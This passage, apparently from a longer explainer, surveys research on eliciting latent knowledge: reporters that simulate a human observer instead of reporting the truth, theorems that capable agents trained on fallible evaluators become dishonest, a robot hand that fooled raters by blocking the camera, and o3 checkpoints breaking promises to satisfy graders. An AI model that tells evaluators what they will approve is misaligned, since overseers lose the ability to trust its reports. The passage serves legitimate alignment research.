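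A plausible result is weaker evidence. Zhang and colleagues applied their method to the time that 620 American students spent on each of 29 screens of mathematics questions. The learned graph had a path through the skills of knowing, applying and reasoning, which fits common ideas about learning. But nobody knows the true graph, and people would probably have found several other graphs plausible too.

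The learned variables may not have to be perfect if they are only needed for a particular calculation. *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (2025) treats them as measurements of the true variables and calls them valid for a task if putting them into the relevant formula gives the same result as the true variables would. The researcher still needs an identifiability theorem or other knowledge to justify assuming that the results match.

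A common check that doesn't require knowing the true variables is to train several models separately and compare the variables they learn, ignoring differences in order and scale. If two models fit the data equally well but their variables still differ, the data don't determine the variables or at least one model hasn't trained properly.

She learns less from agreement between networks. Gresele's lecture slides, *Independent Mechanism Analysis*, give a hypothetical example of two learners, Alice and Bob, who reach the same answer although both have failed to recover the true sources. In the vault, ten networks trained on the false assumption that the variables are independent could all learn the picture's error, $E - W$, instead of the picture. Their agreement would show that training is reliable, but not that the assumption is right.

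Models can also appear to agree when they have learned different variables. Let $W$ have a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, and let the camera's vibration add an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1 centimetres. On undisturbed nights, the $R^2$ between $W$ and $E$ is then $1/1.01$, or about 0.99. If one model has learned a variable for the diamond and another one for the picture, their variables will agree almost perfectly on those nights. Comparing them on nights with looped footage would reveal the difference, but ten models that had all learned $E - W$ would agree on those nights too.

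## Why can training on an observer's judgments not settle which variable was learned?

On undisturbed nights, a person who judges where the diamond is from the picture is almost always right. Suppose she uses her judgments from those nights to train an AI system to report the diamond's position. The system may learn to do that, or it may learn to report what she would conclude from the picture. Training on these judgments does not favor either outcome.

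Christiano and colleagues describe the problem using two networks. The *predictor* receives recent footage and a proposed series of actions, such as locking a door, and predicts what the camera will show next. A search procedure then chooses the actions whose predicted footage looks best to people, which may include tampering with the camera. The *reporter* is a second output attached to the predictor. It uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond on the pedestal?" *Eliciting latent knowledge* is the problem of training the reporter to give the answers that the predictor's calculations support, even about events that people can't see.

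People can't reliably label the hard cases, so the obvious plan is to train the reporter on easy ones, where a weak AI operates the vault and people can spot any tampering and know the right answers. The developers then hope the reporter will also answer hard questions correctly.

### Two reporters that fit the same answers

To show how this plan can fail, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the human each reason with a network of causally linked variables. The predictor might have a separate variable for what is at each point in space. The human might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault", "in a robber's bag" and "abroad".

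A *direct translator* finds the diamond among the predictor's points and converts its location into the human's terms. A *human simulator* uses only the actions and the predicted footage to compute what a person who saw them would conclude. If a thief swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, the direct translator outputs "in a robber's bag" and the human simulator outputs "in the vault". Both reporters fit the training data perfectly because it contains no such cases.

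Better labels can rule out some reporters that simulate an observer, but not all of them. A person could secretly tamper with the vault and label the result herself, since she knows what she did. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred flaws and she exploits one, while an observer checks only three others and notices nothing. Her label rules out a reporter that simulates this observer, but not one that simulates a more thorough observer, who checks all hundred flaws but would still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands.

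Stronger proposals face similar difficulties. If AI assistants help people understand the vault, the reporter can simulate a person with such assistants. People could instead adopt whatever model of the world predicts the footage best, but that model may have no variable for "diamond", in which case they could use it to label only the footage.

### A causal diagram of the training process

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) states the problem mathematically using *causal influence diagrams*, which are causal graphs with special variables for an agent's decisions and for its reward, or *utility*. An arrow from a variable into a decision means that the agent observes that variable before it decides.

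In the first example, an AI answers questions about the weather from measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind. Sunshine affects the measurements, but the developers don't observe it. They can't base a reward directly on it, so the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the reward. The developers can reward only answers that agree with their own judgment.

Giving people the same data as the AI doesn't necessarily solve this. In another example, a drone sends its laser measurements to a human operator, who can't interpret them. The drone's AI may be able to infer the shapes of nearby objects from the same numbers.

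Friedl and colleagues represent a change in circumstances as a perfect or imperfect intervention. An agent is *robustly capable* if its behaviour earns the highest expected reward after every such change. For instance, a robustly capable agent rewarded for reporting the actual wind stops relying on the wind gauge if the gauge jams and always shows calm.

An answer is *truthful* if it gives the variable's actual value. It is *honest* if it gives the value that the agent considers most probable:

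$$P_{\text{agent}}(Y = y \mid o) \ \ge\ P_{\text{agent}}(Y = y' \mid o) \quad \text{for every } y',$$

where $Y$ is the variable in question, $y$ is the answer and $o$ is what the agent observes. A football referee who relies on linesmen with 99 percent accuracy will sometimes give an honest but false decision. So will a referee who wrongly thinks that his linesmen took bribes and ignores their correct report. The first referee lacks information, and the second has a wrong model of the world.

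When neither problem arises, honesty and truthfulness coincide. Friedl and colleagues prove this for agents whose observations determine the right answer and whose capability is above some threshold. They build on Richens and Everitt's theorem that an agent that performs almost optimally after every change must have an almost correct causal model. If its observations also determine the right answer, the agent gives that answer a probability close to 1, so its best guess is true.

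Rewarding true answers would therefore encourage honesty. The difficulty is that developers can reward only answers that look true to them.

### When the evaluator makes mistakes in training

Friedl and colleagues' main example is an agent that reads a piece of code and says whether it is correct. A human engineer judges the same code, and the agent earns 1 if its answer matches her judgment and 0 otherwise. Let $Y$ be whether the code is correct and $J$ her judgment. Her mistakes are *learnable* if, for some question in training,

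$$\arg\max_y P(J = y \mid o) \ \neq\ \arg\max_y P(Y = y \mid o).$$

In words, the best guess about what she will say differs from the best guess about what is true.

Suppose that only 20 percent of the programs that handle time zones in a certain way are correct, but the engineer approves 90 percent of them. Answering "correct" earns 0.9 on average, and answering "incorrect" earns 0.1. An agent therefore does best by answering "correct", even if its own model implies that the code is probably broken. By the first theorem, if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest and acts as an *evaluation simulator*. An evaluation simulator generalizes the human simulator to any source of feedback.

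Unpredictable mistakes don't necessarily have this effect. If the engineer instead judged the code correctly but recorded the wrong verdict in a random 5 percent of cases, "incorrect" would earn 0.77 on average and "correct" 0.23, so the honest answer would still earn more.

A wrong answer counts as dishonest only if the agent has an accurate model of the world. An agent that performs well only on the training data might share the engineer's false belief about time zones, in which case it would give the same wrong answer honestly. The theorem's conclusion therefore requires an agent capable enough to have learned the truth, which is also the kind whose knowledge people would most want to elicit.

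Christiano and colleagues note that systematic errors in the labels favour the human simulator, but they consider this problem easier to solve than the one that remains when every label is correct. If a training method learns the direct translator from 10,000 examples, it can tolerate an error rate well below 1 in 10,000. Developers could also penalize only answers that are clearly worse than an alternative, and have an AI critic point out where a human label might be wrong.

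### When the evaluator makes no mistakes in training

Now suppose that the training programs are simple enough for the engineer to judge every one correctly. After training, the agent also reads programs with subtle flaws that she would miss:

| Program | Used in training? | Actually correct? | Engineer's judgment | Honest agent | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short sorting routine | Yes | Yes | Correct | Correct | Correct |
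| The same routine with an obvious error | Yes | No | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| Long program with a hidden flaw | No | No | Correct | Incorrect | Correct |

The two agents differ only in the last row. Their goals correspond to the utility functions $U$, which rewards the most probable value of $Y$, and $\tilde U$, which rewards the answer that matches $J$. Friedl and colleagues call a training environment *ambiguous* between two utility functions if both have the same optimal policies under every training condition. This environment is ambiguous between $U$ and $\tilde U$ because $J$ always equals $Y$ in training.

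The second theorem concerns an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some under other conditions. If a training strategy is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable in training, it may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. The proof constructs one:

1. Take an agent with a correct model of the world that pursues $\tilde U$ under all conditions.
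2. In training, its policies are also optimal for $U$, because the two functions have the same optimal policies there.
3. The agent is therefore robustly capable in training, and an indifferent strategy may produce it.
4. Under a condition where the evaluator is wrong, the agent gives her wrong answer.

The same argument applies beyond questions and answers, to any two goals that agree in training but later require different behaviour. Learning the unintended goal is known as *goal misgeneralisation*. In a well-known example, a game-playing agent was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right.

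### What the theorems leave open

The second theorem establishes that an evaluation simulator is possible, but not how likely it is. Its most important condition is indifference. Friedl and colleagues call a strategy indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it could produce either. Their abstract makes the broader claim that no strategy based on feedback that depends only on behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent. But such a strategy need not be indifferent, because gradient descent, the usual training method, might reliably find one of two agents that fit the feedback equally well. If developers could prove that it finds the honest one, they would have a guarantee of honesty.

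Developers could also use the agent's internal calculations to choose between the direct translator and the human simulator, which the theorem doesn't rule out. Christiano and colleagues considered several ways to do this and found a possible counterexample to each. For instance, developers could penalize complex reporters, since a human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning and a direct translator needs only a dictionary between the predictor's concepts and ours. But the dictionary may grow as the predictor's concepts become more remote from ours, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size. For a large enough predictor, the simulator could be simpler than the translator.

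Another option is to penalize reporters that rely on results the predictor calculates late, because it calculates the predicted footage last. This fails if a thief first loops the footage and then steals the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the loop is in place, a reporter can work out that people will believe the diamond is safe, before the predictor has calculated whether the thief steals it.

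The Alignment Research Center, which published the original problem, later held a contest that drew 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* describes a family of them based on two situations with identical footage, one with the diamond in place and one with the diamond stolen. A direct translator answers differently in the two situations and a human simulator does not, so developers might reward reporters whose answers vary more. But a reporter whose answers don't depend on whether the diamond is there can also earn this reward, by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the situations a human would consider possible.

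These counterexamples show that each penalty fails in some conceivable case, but not that it would fail in ordinary networks. In practice, Christiano and colleagues would combine several of the penalties.

Friedl and colleagues also assume that the developers and the agent describe the world with the same variables and that each question clearly refers to one of them. If the agent has no variable for "diamond", their definition doesn't determine which answer would be honest. This assumption makes the impossibility result stronger, since the problem arises even when both sides use the same variables. But a method that works under this assumption might not work for an AI with very different concepts.

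### Evidence from a real training run

Whether training favours the evaluator's judgment is an empirical question. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied a related question in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They further trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the automated grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and a second copy on documents in which these preferences are reversed. They then gave both copies a task that could be completed only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

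| Version of the model | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The later version's behaviour depended much more on what the documents said about the grader. There was a similar trend when the conflict was over neutral coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks.

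The team needed documents about both parties because an earlier design, which described only one party's preference, had failed. In tests on models trained to please a known party, documents about another party's preference led the models to attribute the same preference to the known party. Intervening on one belief therefore also changed the other, much as moving the diamond changes the picture. The team separated the beliefs by giving the two parties opposite preferences in the documents.

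The experiment is evidence that reinforcement learning can move a model towards its grader's preferences when these conflict with its developers' wishes. It doesn't show that the model had become a human simulator, because the conflict was between what the grader and the developers wanted, not between what is true and what an observer would believe. The models also had no safety training, and Højmark and colleagues limit their conclusions to the kinds of task they tested.

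### The parallel with identifiability

The second theorem has the same structure as the rotation of two Gaussian variables, which a researcher could not detect by collecting more records of the same kind. In the theorem, two goals have the same optimal policies under every training condition, so more feedback under those conditions can't distinguish them. In both cases, the researcher needs either a different kind of data or a justified assumption that rules out one candidate.

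The parallel is even closer in work that asks what an evaluator's feedback reveals about her values. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) considers evaluators who see only part of what an AI does. If the learning system knows how they form beliefs from what they see, their feedback identifies their values up to an ambiguity that the paper characterizes exactly. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, replace beliefs about whole sequences of events with beliefs about a few features. Let the vector $r$ state how much the evaluator values each feature. If $\lambda$ lists the features that the AI's behaviour really has, and $b$ lists those that she believes it has, then

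$$\text{true value} = \langle \lambda, r \rangle, \qquad \text{feedback} = \langle b, r \rangle .$$

One of their examples is a real experiment in which a simulated robot hand had to grasp a ball. The hand sometimes only hovered between the ball and the camera, and evaluators approved because they thought it had grasped the ball. If the first feature is "holds the ball" and the second is "blocks the view of the ball", the behaviour has features $\lambda = (0, 1)$, but the evaluator believes $b = (1, 0)$, so her approval reveals $r_1$, the value of holding the ball. A system with access to her beliefs can attribute her approval to grasping rather than to blocking the view.

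Every value of $r_2$ fits the feedback equally well. A video from the side would show her that the hand only blocks the view, which would give $b = (0, 1)$ and determine $r_2$. In general, two sets of values fit the same feedback if their difference has zero dot product with every belief vector she forms. The ambiguity about true value disappears if her belief vectors span all the combinations of features that can occur.

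This approach can use mistaken judgments, but it doesn't solve the problem of the two reporters. To apply the inferred values, the system must know which features its behaviour really has, which is the kind of fact the reporter should supply. Lang and Forré suggest that adapted AI models might represent human beliefs well enough for the method, but they have not tested this.

### Policies and representations

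The parallel with identifiability is limited. The impossibility theorem is about policies, meaning which answers an agent gives, while the theorems on causal representation learning are about representations, meaning which variables a model recovers from data. Success or failure at one doesn't imply the same at the other.

The evaluation simulator in the proof has a correct model of the world. It represents the hidden flaw in the code and still answers "correct", because its goal is to match the engineer's judgment. So the theorem doesn't imply that the truth is missing from the agent's internal state, or that nobody could recover it from there. A researcher who records that state has data that the feedback doesn't contain.

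Recovering the right variables doesn't make a reporter honest. Even if a network recovered the state of the world $W$ and the observer's evidence $E$ elementwise, its reporter could still base every answer on $E$. A researcher who knew which variable was $W$ would still have to read it directly or make the reporter's answers depend on it.

The human simulator's answer also differs from $E$, because it is the conclusion a person draws from the evidence and so depends on her assumptions too. Two people who see the same footage may disagree about whether the diamond is safe if only one of them knows that someone can loop the footage.

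## Which pairs would separate the world state from the observer's evidence?

On undisturbed nights, a reporter that reads the diamond's position and one that reads the picture give nearly the same answers. Pairs of records can distinguish them only if one of the two quantities changes without the other. None of the papers discussed so far works out this case, so the calculations below are new applications of their definitions and theorems to the vault.

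As before, let $W$ be a standard Gaussian, in centimetres, and let $E := W + N_E$, where the vibration $N_E$ has a standard deviation of 0.1, so that $W$ and $E$ correlate at about 0.995. A researcher fits a *readout*, a formula that computes one number from the AI's *activations*, the numbers that its network calculates internally. Suppose for now that the activations determine both $W$ and $E$, and that the readout is a weighted average:

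$$r = aW + bE, \qquad a + b = 1 .$$

The weights add up to 1 so that $r$ gives the right position whenever the picture is accurate. With $a = 1$ the readout is the diamond's actual position, and with $b = 1$ it is the position shown in the picture. If the observer trusts the camera, a human simulator's answer is $E$.

On an ordinary night $r = W + bN_E$, so the mean squared error of $r$ as a measure of $W$ is $0.01\,b^2$. Even a readout that relies entirely on the picture is typically off by only a millimetre. If the training labels come from someone who reads the position off the picture, the error against those labels is $0.01\,a^2$, which slightly favours a readout that relies on the picture. This is a small case of Friedl and colleagues' theorem about evaluators whose mistakes an agent can learn.

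### Three kinds of pair

In a *moved-diamond pair*, someone moves the diamond to a new random position $\tilde W$, and the live picture changes with it. In a *looped pair*, someone leaves the diamond in place and plays old footage, in which the diamond's position $\tilde E$ is an independent standard Gaussian. In a *frozen-picture pair*, someone freezes the picture and then moves the diamond.

The difference between two independent draws has a variance equal to the sum of their variances. This is $1 + 1 = 2$ for $\tilde W - W$ and $1 + 1.01 = 2.01$ for $\tilde E - E$. The expected squared change in the readout is therefore:

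| Pair | Formula | Reads the diamond ($b = 0$) | Half and half ($b = 0.5$) | Reads the picture ($b = 1$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved diamond | $2(a+b)^2 = 2$ | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Looped | $2.01\,b^2$ | 0 | 0.50 | 2.01 |
| Frozen picture | $2a^2$ | 2 | 0.50 | 0 |

The researcher can distinguish the three readouts with looped pairs, but not with any number of moved-diamond pairs. Training the readout to stay the same within each looped pair forces $b$ to zero, which leaves a readout of the diamond. Training the same way on frozen-picture pairs leaves a readout of the picture, because only the picture stays the same within those pairs. Frozen-picture pairs are still useful as a test, since a readout of the diamond has to change when the diamond does.

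Shu and colleagues define consistency using the expected squared change, so a readout with $b = 0$ is consistent with $W$ in their sense.

In practice the change will never be exactly zero. If the researcher accepts a mean squared change of 0.01 in looped pairs, $b$ can be at most $\sqrt{0.01/2.01}$, or about 0.07. The same tolerance is much too loose if the tampering is mild. If someone only bumps the camera, so that $N_E$ takes a new value with the same spread as before, the expected squared change is $0.02\,b^2$, and a readout with $b = 0.7$ passes. If a thief later loops footage that shows the diamond in the middle while it is really 2 centimetres to the right, this readout gives 0.6.

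Without the condition $a + b = 1$, moved-diamond pairs do carry some information. The readout then changes by $2(a+b)^2$ on average, which is zero for the picture's error, $E - W$. If a researcher used this error as an alarm for tampering, the pairs would hardly constrain what the alarm does when the picture is wrong by several centimetres, because they come from nights with a working camera, when the error is about a millimetre.

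### Which theorems apply

The readout can be any smooth function of $W$ and $E$, not only a weighted average. For looped pairs, where $W$ is the unchanging block, the theorem of von Kügelgen and colleagues about the part that never changes shows that any smooth readout that stays the same in almost every pair depends on $W$ alone. The theorem also covers frozen-picture pairs, where $E$ is the unchanging block. In the causal interpretation von Kügelgen and colleagues give, the changing variables can't cause the unchanging ones, whereas in frozen-picture pairs $W$ changes and normally causes $E$. But their proof uses only the distribution of the pairs, so it works for either block.

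The researcher has to know that the diamond stayed put in every pair she uses. The theorem of Brehmer and colleagues doesn't require her to know this. Given an unsorted collection of moved-diamond pairs, looped pairs and pairs in which nothing changed, it recovers both $W$ and $E$, up to order and rescaling. But every intervention has to be perfect and atomic, which rules out frozen-picture pairs because they replace two equations.

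**Tampering that depends on the diamond.** A competent thief chooses footage that looks right. If the false picture shows $W + T$, where $T$ is an independent error with standard deviation $t$, the expected squared change becomes $b^2(0.01 + t^2)$. This is $1.01\,b^2$ for a crude forgery with $t = 1$, and $0.02\,b^2$ for one as accurate as the live camera, with $t = 0.1$. Looped pairs constrain the readout less when the forgery is closer to the truth.

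These pairs can still isolate $W$. The formal theorem of von Kügelgen and colleagues lets the new values depend only on the old values of the same variables, but their causal interpretation also allows dependence on the unchanging block. The proof still works in this case if, for every position of the diamond, the false picture can differ slightly from the live one in either direction. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* also describes the theorem as recovering the unchanged variables under imperfect interventions.

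If all the tampering depends on $W$, however, the researcher can't tell the evidence variable $E$ from a blend such as $E + W$, as in Brehmer and colleagues' counterexample for imperfect interventions. This does little harm when she wants to find out about the diamond, since she can look at the picture herself.

If the same thief tends to steal diamonds and loop footage, the diamond's position and the picture's error are no longer independent. This violates the assumption in Brehmer and colleagues' theorem that the noise terms are independent, unless the record also reveals the thief as a separate variable. Brehmer and colleagues call such hidden common causes an unsolved problem. Looped pairs in which the diamond certainly stayed put avoid this problem, because von Kügelgen and colleagues allow any dependence between the two blocks.

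**A perfect camera.** Suppose the camera doesn't vibrate, so $E$ equals $W$ unless someone tampers. Brehmer and colleagues' theorem requires $E$ to have its own noise term, and here it has none. On ordinary nights all the points $(W, E)$ lie on the line $E = W$, so every readout with $a + b = 1$ gives the same answers.

The variables to recover in this case are $W$ and $T$, where $T$ is the amount by which someone has shifted the picture, so $E = W + T$. The theorems can apply to $W$ and $T$ if $T$ varies continuously, which requires nights with many different amounts of tampering. If $T$ is zero on nearly all nights and 3 centimetres on the rest, its distribution has no density and the smooth theorems don't apply. A loop that plays regardless of the diamond's position is an imperfect intervention on $T$, because the shift is then $\tilde E - W$, which depends on that position. Looped pairs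 still isolate $W$, for the reason given above.

If $W$ is a yes-or-no variable that indicates only whether the diamond is there, the theorems about smooth functions no longer apply. Von Kügelgen and colleagues assume continuous variables, although the object classes in their images are discrete. Zhang and colleagues cover yes-or-no variables, but only if each variable affects measurements that the other doesn't.

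When someone knows that the diamond stayed put, a much simpler argument is enough. Let $E$ indicate whether the picture shows a diamond. Ordinary nights, on which people know the right answer, fix the readout for two of the four combinations. Now add pairs of records from an empty vault, one with the live picture and one with old footage of the diamond:

| Diamond | Picture shows | Answer fixed by ordinary nights | Answer after adding the pairs |
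|---|---|---|---|
| There | A diamond | Yes | Yes |
| Gone | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| Gone | A diamond | Open | No |
| There | An empty pedestal | Open | Open |

The readout must give the same answer in the third row as in the second, because the pairs link the two. The third row, where the diamond has been stolen but the picture looks reassuring, is the case that matters most. Determining the answer in the fourth row would require leaving the diamond in place and playing footage of an empty pedestal.

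The table assumes that the readout treats all records with the same combination alike. Real records also differ in other ways, including how the false picture came about.

### Kinds of tampering that nobody staged

Suppose the vault also has a pressure pad, which registers the diamond's position as $P := W + N_P$, again with an error of a millimetre. The readout can now use all three variables:

$$r = aW + bE + cP, \qquad a + b + c = 1 .$$

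Looping the footage doesn't affect the pad, so the expected squared change is still $2.01\,b^2$ and doesn't constrain $c$. A readout of the pad, $r = P$, therefore has zero change on every looped pair. It also matches the truth to within a millimetre on ordinary nights, but it fails when a thief rigs the pad. In the theorem's terms, the unchanging block now contains both the diamond and the pad, and the pairs recover only the block. Pairs in which someone rigs only the pad add the term $2.01\,c^2$, which constrains $c$.

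It might seem more efficient to stage the most convincing forgery, with the camera and the pad both showing the same false position. The expected squared change is then

$$2(b + c)^2 + 0.01\,(b^2 + c^2) .$$

The first term vanishes if $c = -b$, which leaves only $0.02\,b^2$. With a tolerance of 0.01, the researcher would accept the readout $r = W + 0.7\,(E - P)$. This readout works well when the two instruments agree, even if both are wrong. But if a thief loops only the footage, $P$ stays close to $W$ and the readout becomes roughly $0.3\,W + 0.7\,E$, so a readout trained only on sophisticated forgeries can fail on a crude one. The researcher can prevent this by tampering with the instruments separately as well as together, and by varying amounts. Von Kügelgen and colleagues found a similar problem with edited photographs, whose properties often change together.

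*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that research on the internal workings of networks typically needs observations under several interventions to identify latent variables. In the vault example, the pairs would have to include at least one kind of tampering for each instrument that could make the readout wrong.

Some kinds of tampering will always be missing from the staged pairs. For example, nobody can stage the attack that Christiano and colleagues imagine, which is based on physics that no human understands. For such attacks, the theorems don't guarantee that the readout will report the diamond correctly, but they don't imply that it will fail either. A readout that has had to ignore fifty kinds of forgery may well ignore a new one, but only experiments can establish whether networks generalize this way.

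### Who can certify that the diamond stayed put

The researcher has to know that the diamond was in the same place in both records of a pair, but she doesn't need a label saying where it was. This is the match pairing of Shu and colleagues, with $W$ as the shared factor.

An observer who judges from the picture can't supply this information. She would say that the diamond had moved in a looped pair, because the picture changes, and that it had not moved in a frozen-picture pair, because the picture stays the same. Training on the pairs she certified would drive $a$ to zero and produce a readout of the picture.

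Occasional errors do less damage, at least in the linear case. Let a share $q$ of the certified pairs be frozen-picture pairs and the rest genuine looped pairs. The researcher then minimizes

$$(1 - q)\cdot 2.01\,b^2 + q \cdot 2\,(1 - b)^2, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad b = \frac{2q}{2.01 - 0.01\,q} \approx q .$$

If 5 percent of the certificates are wrong, the picture gets a weight of about 5 percent. A flexible network could do worse if most of the false certificates involve one method of freezing the picture and that method leaves a trace in the activations. The network can then learn to rely on the picture whenever that trace is present.

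The operator who stages a pair is best placed to certify it, just as she could label her own tampering in Christiano and colleagues' proposal. She could lock the diamond in place, then record one night with the live picture and the next with old footage playing. She doesn't have to reproduce the first night exactly. The camera's vibration will differ between the two nights, but it affects only the picture, which is supposed to change anyway. So isolating $W$ doesn't require true counterfactual pairs, which nobody can obtain from a real vault.

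She does have to put the diamond in different places for different pairs, because the readout can't learn anything from a position that never varies. She also has to vary everything else between the two nights of each pair. If the same guard is on duty on both nights of every pair, the guard's identity belongs to the unchanging block too. The readout could then use it freely, just as von Kügelgen and colleagues' network recorded the background colour shared by two crops of a picture.

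Her certificate is only as reliable as her reasons for believing the diamond didn't move. If she relies on an alarm that the AI system controls, the alarm is one more piece of evidence that someone could have forged. A mechanical lock she inspected herself is better. In a simulator, the program fixes $W$ directly, so the certificate can't be wrong. But it then concerns a simulated diamond, and the readout still has to work on a real one.

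An accurate predictive model cannot replace a certificate, because a model can get the statistics of every intervention right and still match individual cases incorrectly, as the vault with the reversed vibration showed. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves that neither more data of this kind nor a larger model would fix this. For example, a model of the vault could generate perfectly realistic live and looped nights but pair nights on which the diamond was in different places.

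### Which variable is the diamond

Brehmer and colleagues' theorem leaves the order of the variables open, so a researcher who has recovered $W$ and $E$ from an unsorted collection of pairs still has to find out which is which. With only two variables she can work it out. The learned graph has an arrow from one to the other, and she knows that diamonds affect pictures. She could also compare each variable with the picture on nights when they disagree. In a real AI system there may be thousands of variables, many of which are upstream of the picture and closely track the diamond on ordinary nights. She then needs some pairs for which she knows what happened. Different variables respond to them differently:

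| Variable | Moved diamond | Looped footage | Frozen picture, diamond moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond, $W$ | Changes | Same | Changes |
| Picture, $E$ | Changes | Changes | Same |
| Picture's error, $E - W$ | Same | Changes | Changes |
| Pressure pad, $P$ | Changes | Same | Changes |

Pairs with looped footage are enough to tell the diamond from the picture, and pairs in which the diamond is moved rule out variables unrelated to either, such as the date. But the diamond and the pad have identical rows, so someone has to rig the pad to tell them apart. Naming a variable therefore takes much the same interventions as isolating it from the other instruments.

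Starting with certified pairs may therefore be simpler than recovering all the variables and naming them afterwards. If the unchanging block contains only $W$, the researcher can identify it because she knows what the operator held fixed.

Its scale is still unknown. The recovered variable could be $-W$ or $W^3$, and she needs to know which values mean that the diamond is on its pedestal. Ordinary nights couldn't help her choose between $W$ and $E$, but they can help her calibrate the variable once she has isolated it. $W$ and $E$ differ by only a millimetre on those nights, so people's judgments from the picture are accurate enough for this. The calibration is reliable only for positions that occur on ordinary nights. If the diamond never leaves the pedestal on those nights, she has to guess which values the variable takes when it does.

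### What the model itself can know

All of these results assume that the activations determine $W$. If the activations contain the picture and nothing else about the diamond, a readout that stays the same in looped pairs can't depend on the picture, so it can't track the diamond. The researcher could at least detect this failure, because no readout would both give the right answers on ordinary nights and stay the same when someone loops the footage.

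Christiano and colleagues offer informal signs that a model knows a fact. Something in its calculations should reliably track the fact, and the model should make better predictions because of it. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026), a study of how language models represent yes-or-no concepts, gives some evidence that larger models represent more of what a researcher might look for. It reports that across 27 pairs of concepts, the representations determined the concepts more sharply as the models grew from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. But its theorem recovers the concepts only up to linear mixtures, so it does not rule out recovering $aW + bE$ instead of $W$ alone.

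Even a very capable model has no direct access to the diamond. It has its own evidence, from which it can form an estimate, and the estimate behaves differently from $W$ in pairs. Suppose the AI has the camera and a cheaper pressure pad, whose error has a standard deviation of 0.5 centimetres. On an ordinary night, its best estimate weights each reading by the inverse of its variance:

$$\hat W = \frac{100\,E + 4\,P}{1 + 100 + 4} \approx 0.95\,E + 0.04\,P ,$$

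where the 1 in the denominator comes from the diamond's usual spread. This estimate is honest in Friedl and colleagues' sense, because it is the value the AI considers most probable. It also relies almost entirely on the picture, since the camera is normally the better instrument.

Now someone loops the footage and leaves the diamond and the pad alone. The table gives the expected squared change in four possible readouts:

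| Readout | Expected squared change |
|---|---|
| The diamond itself | 0 |
| The pad | 0 |
| Honest estimate, if the AI recognizes the loop | 0.19 |
| Honest estimate, if the AI doesn't notice the loop | 1.82 |

An AI that recognizes the loop stops using the picture and falls back on $0.8\,P$, so its estimate shifts somewhat although the diamond hasn't moved. If the AI doesn't notice the loop, its estimate changes nearly as much as a readout of the picture, whose expected squared change is 2.01. In both cases, training for an unchanged readout penalizes the honest estimate and favours the pad. On ordinary nights, an estimate from the pad alone is much less accurate, with a mean squared error of 0.2, compared with about 0.01 for the honest estimate.

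Looped pairs are therefore suitable for training only if the AI can tell from its own evidence that something is wrong. If it can't, its honest answer is mistaken, and no readout can recover knowledge that the AI doesn't have. The operator can check this when she stages the tampering, because she knows where she put the diamond. She can train a second network to predict the diamond's position from the AI's activations, using her own records as labels, and test it on other looped nights.

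Experiments with small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, support the idea that activations hold estimates. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, had a language model write ordinary text while a hidden variable with eight possible values influenced its word choice. He then trained a smaller model on the text and fitted a linear formula to predict the variable from that model's activations. The formula identified the variable's current value correctly 57.7 percent of the time. An ideal observer who knew exactly how the text was generated was right only 76.2 percent of the time, because the text didn't contain enough evidence to always identify the value. The activations held a noisier version of the ideal observer's probabilities.

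Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, studied a case closer to the vault's, with two hidden quantities that influence each other. They trained transformers on the signals that two simple simulated agents exchanged. The networks kept their estimates of the two agents' hidden states in separate parts of the activations, and linear formulas recovered each estimate with an $R^2$ of at least 0.992. When the team replaced the estimate for one agent, the network's predictions moved about 98 percent of the way to what the new estimate implied.

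A network could in principle keep its estimate of the diamond's position separate from its estimate of what the observer believes in the same way. But Ehrlich and colleagues' proof that the ideal estimates for the two agents stay separate assumes that the estimates start out uncorrelated and that the network receives every signal. When the team merged some of the signals, so that the network received less detail, the separation broke down. This kind of editing also worked poorly for some pairs of agents. An AI that watches a vault through a few instruments is like the network with merged signals, and its uncertainty about the diamond may be linked to its uncertainty about the camera. If it can't tell whether "the diamond is gone and someone looped the footage" or "all is well", its two estimates rise and fall together, and no pair of observations that leaves it undecided will separate them.

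## What have paired texts recovered from the activations of language models?

Pairs are easier to make from text than in a vault. A researcher can change only one detail of a passage and record a language model's activations for both versions. Some researchers have applied the theorems of causal representation learning to these activations. Others have run experiments on stories in which a character doesn't know the facts or is wrong about them. These experiments come closest to testing whether a model separates $W$ from $E$.

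### Differences between paired texts

*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) starts from pairs of texts that differ in several unknown ways. In one example, "pretty pink round matte frame" becomes "ugly grey round metallic frame", which changes three concepts but keeps the shape and the object the same.

Let $c$ list the concepts in a text. Let $z$ be the text's *embedding*, here the activations at its last token (a word or piece of a word) after the network's final layer. The method relies on the *linear representation hypothesis*, which holds that the embedding is a linear function of the concepts, $z = Ac$. The difference between two embeddings is then

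$$\tilde z - z = A(\tilde c - c) = A_V\,\delta_V ,$$

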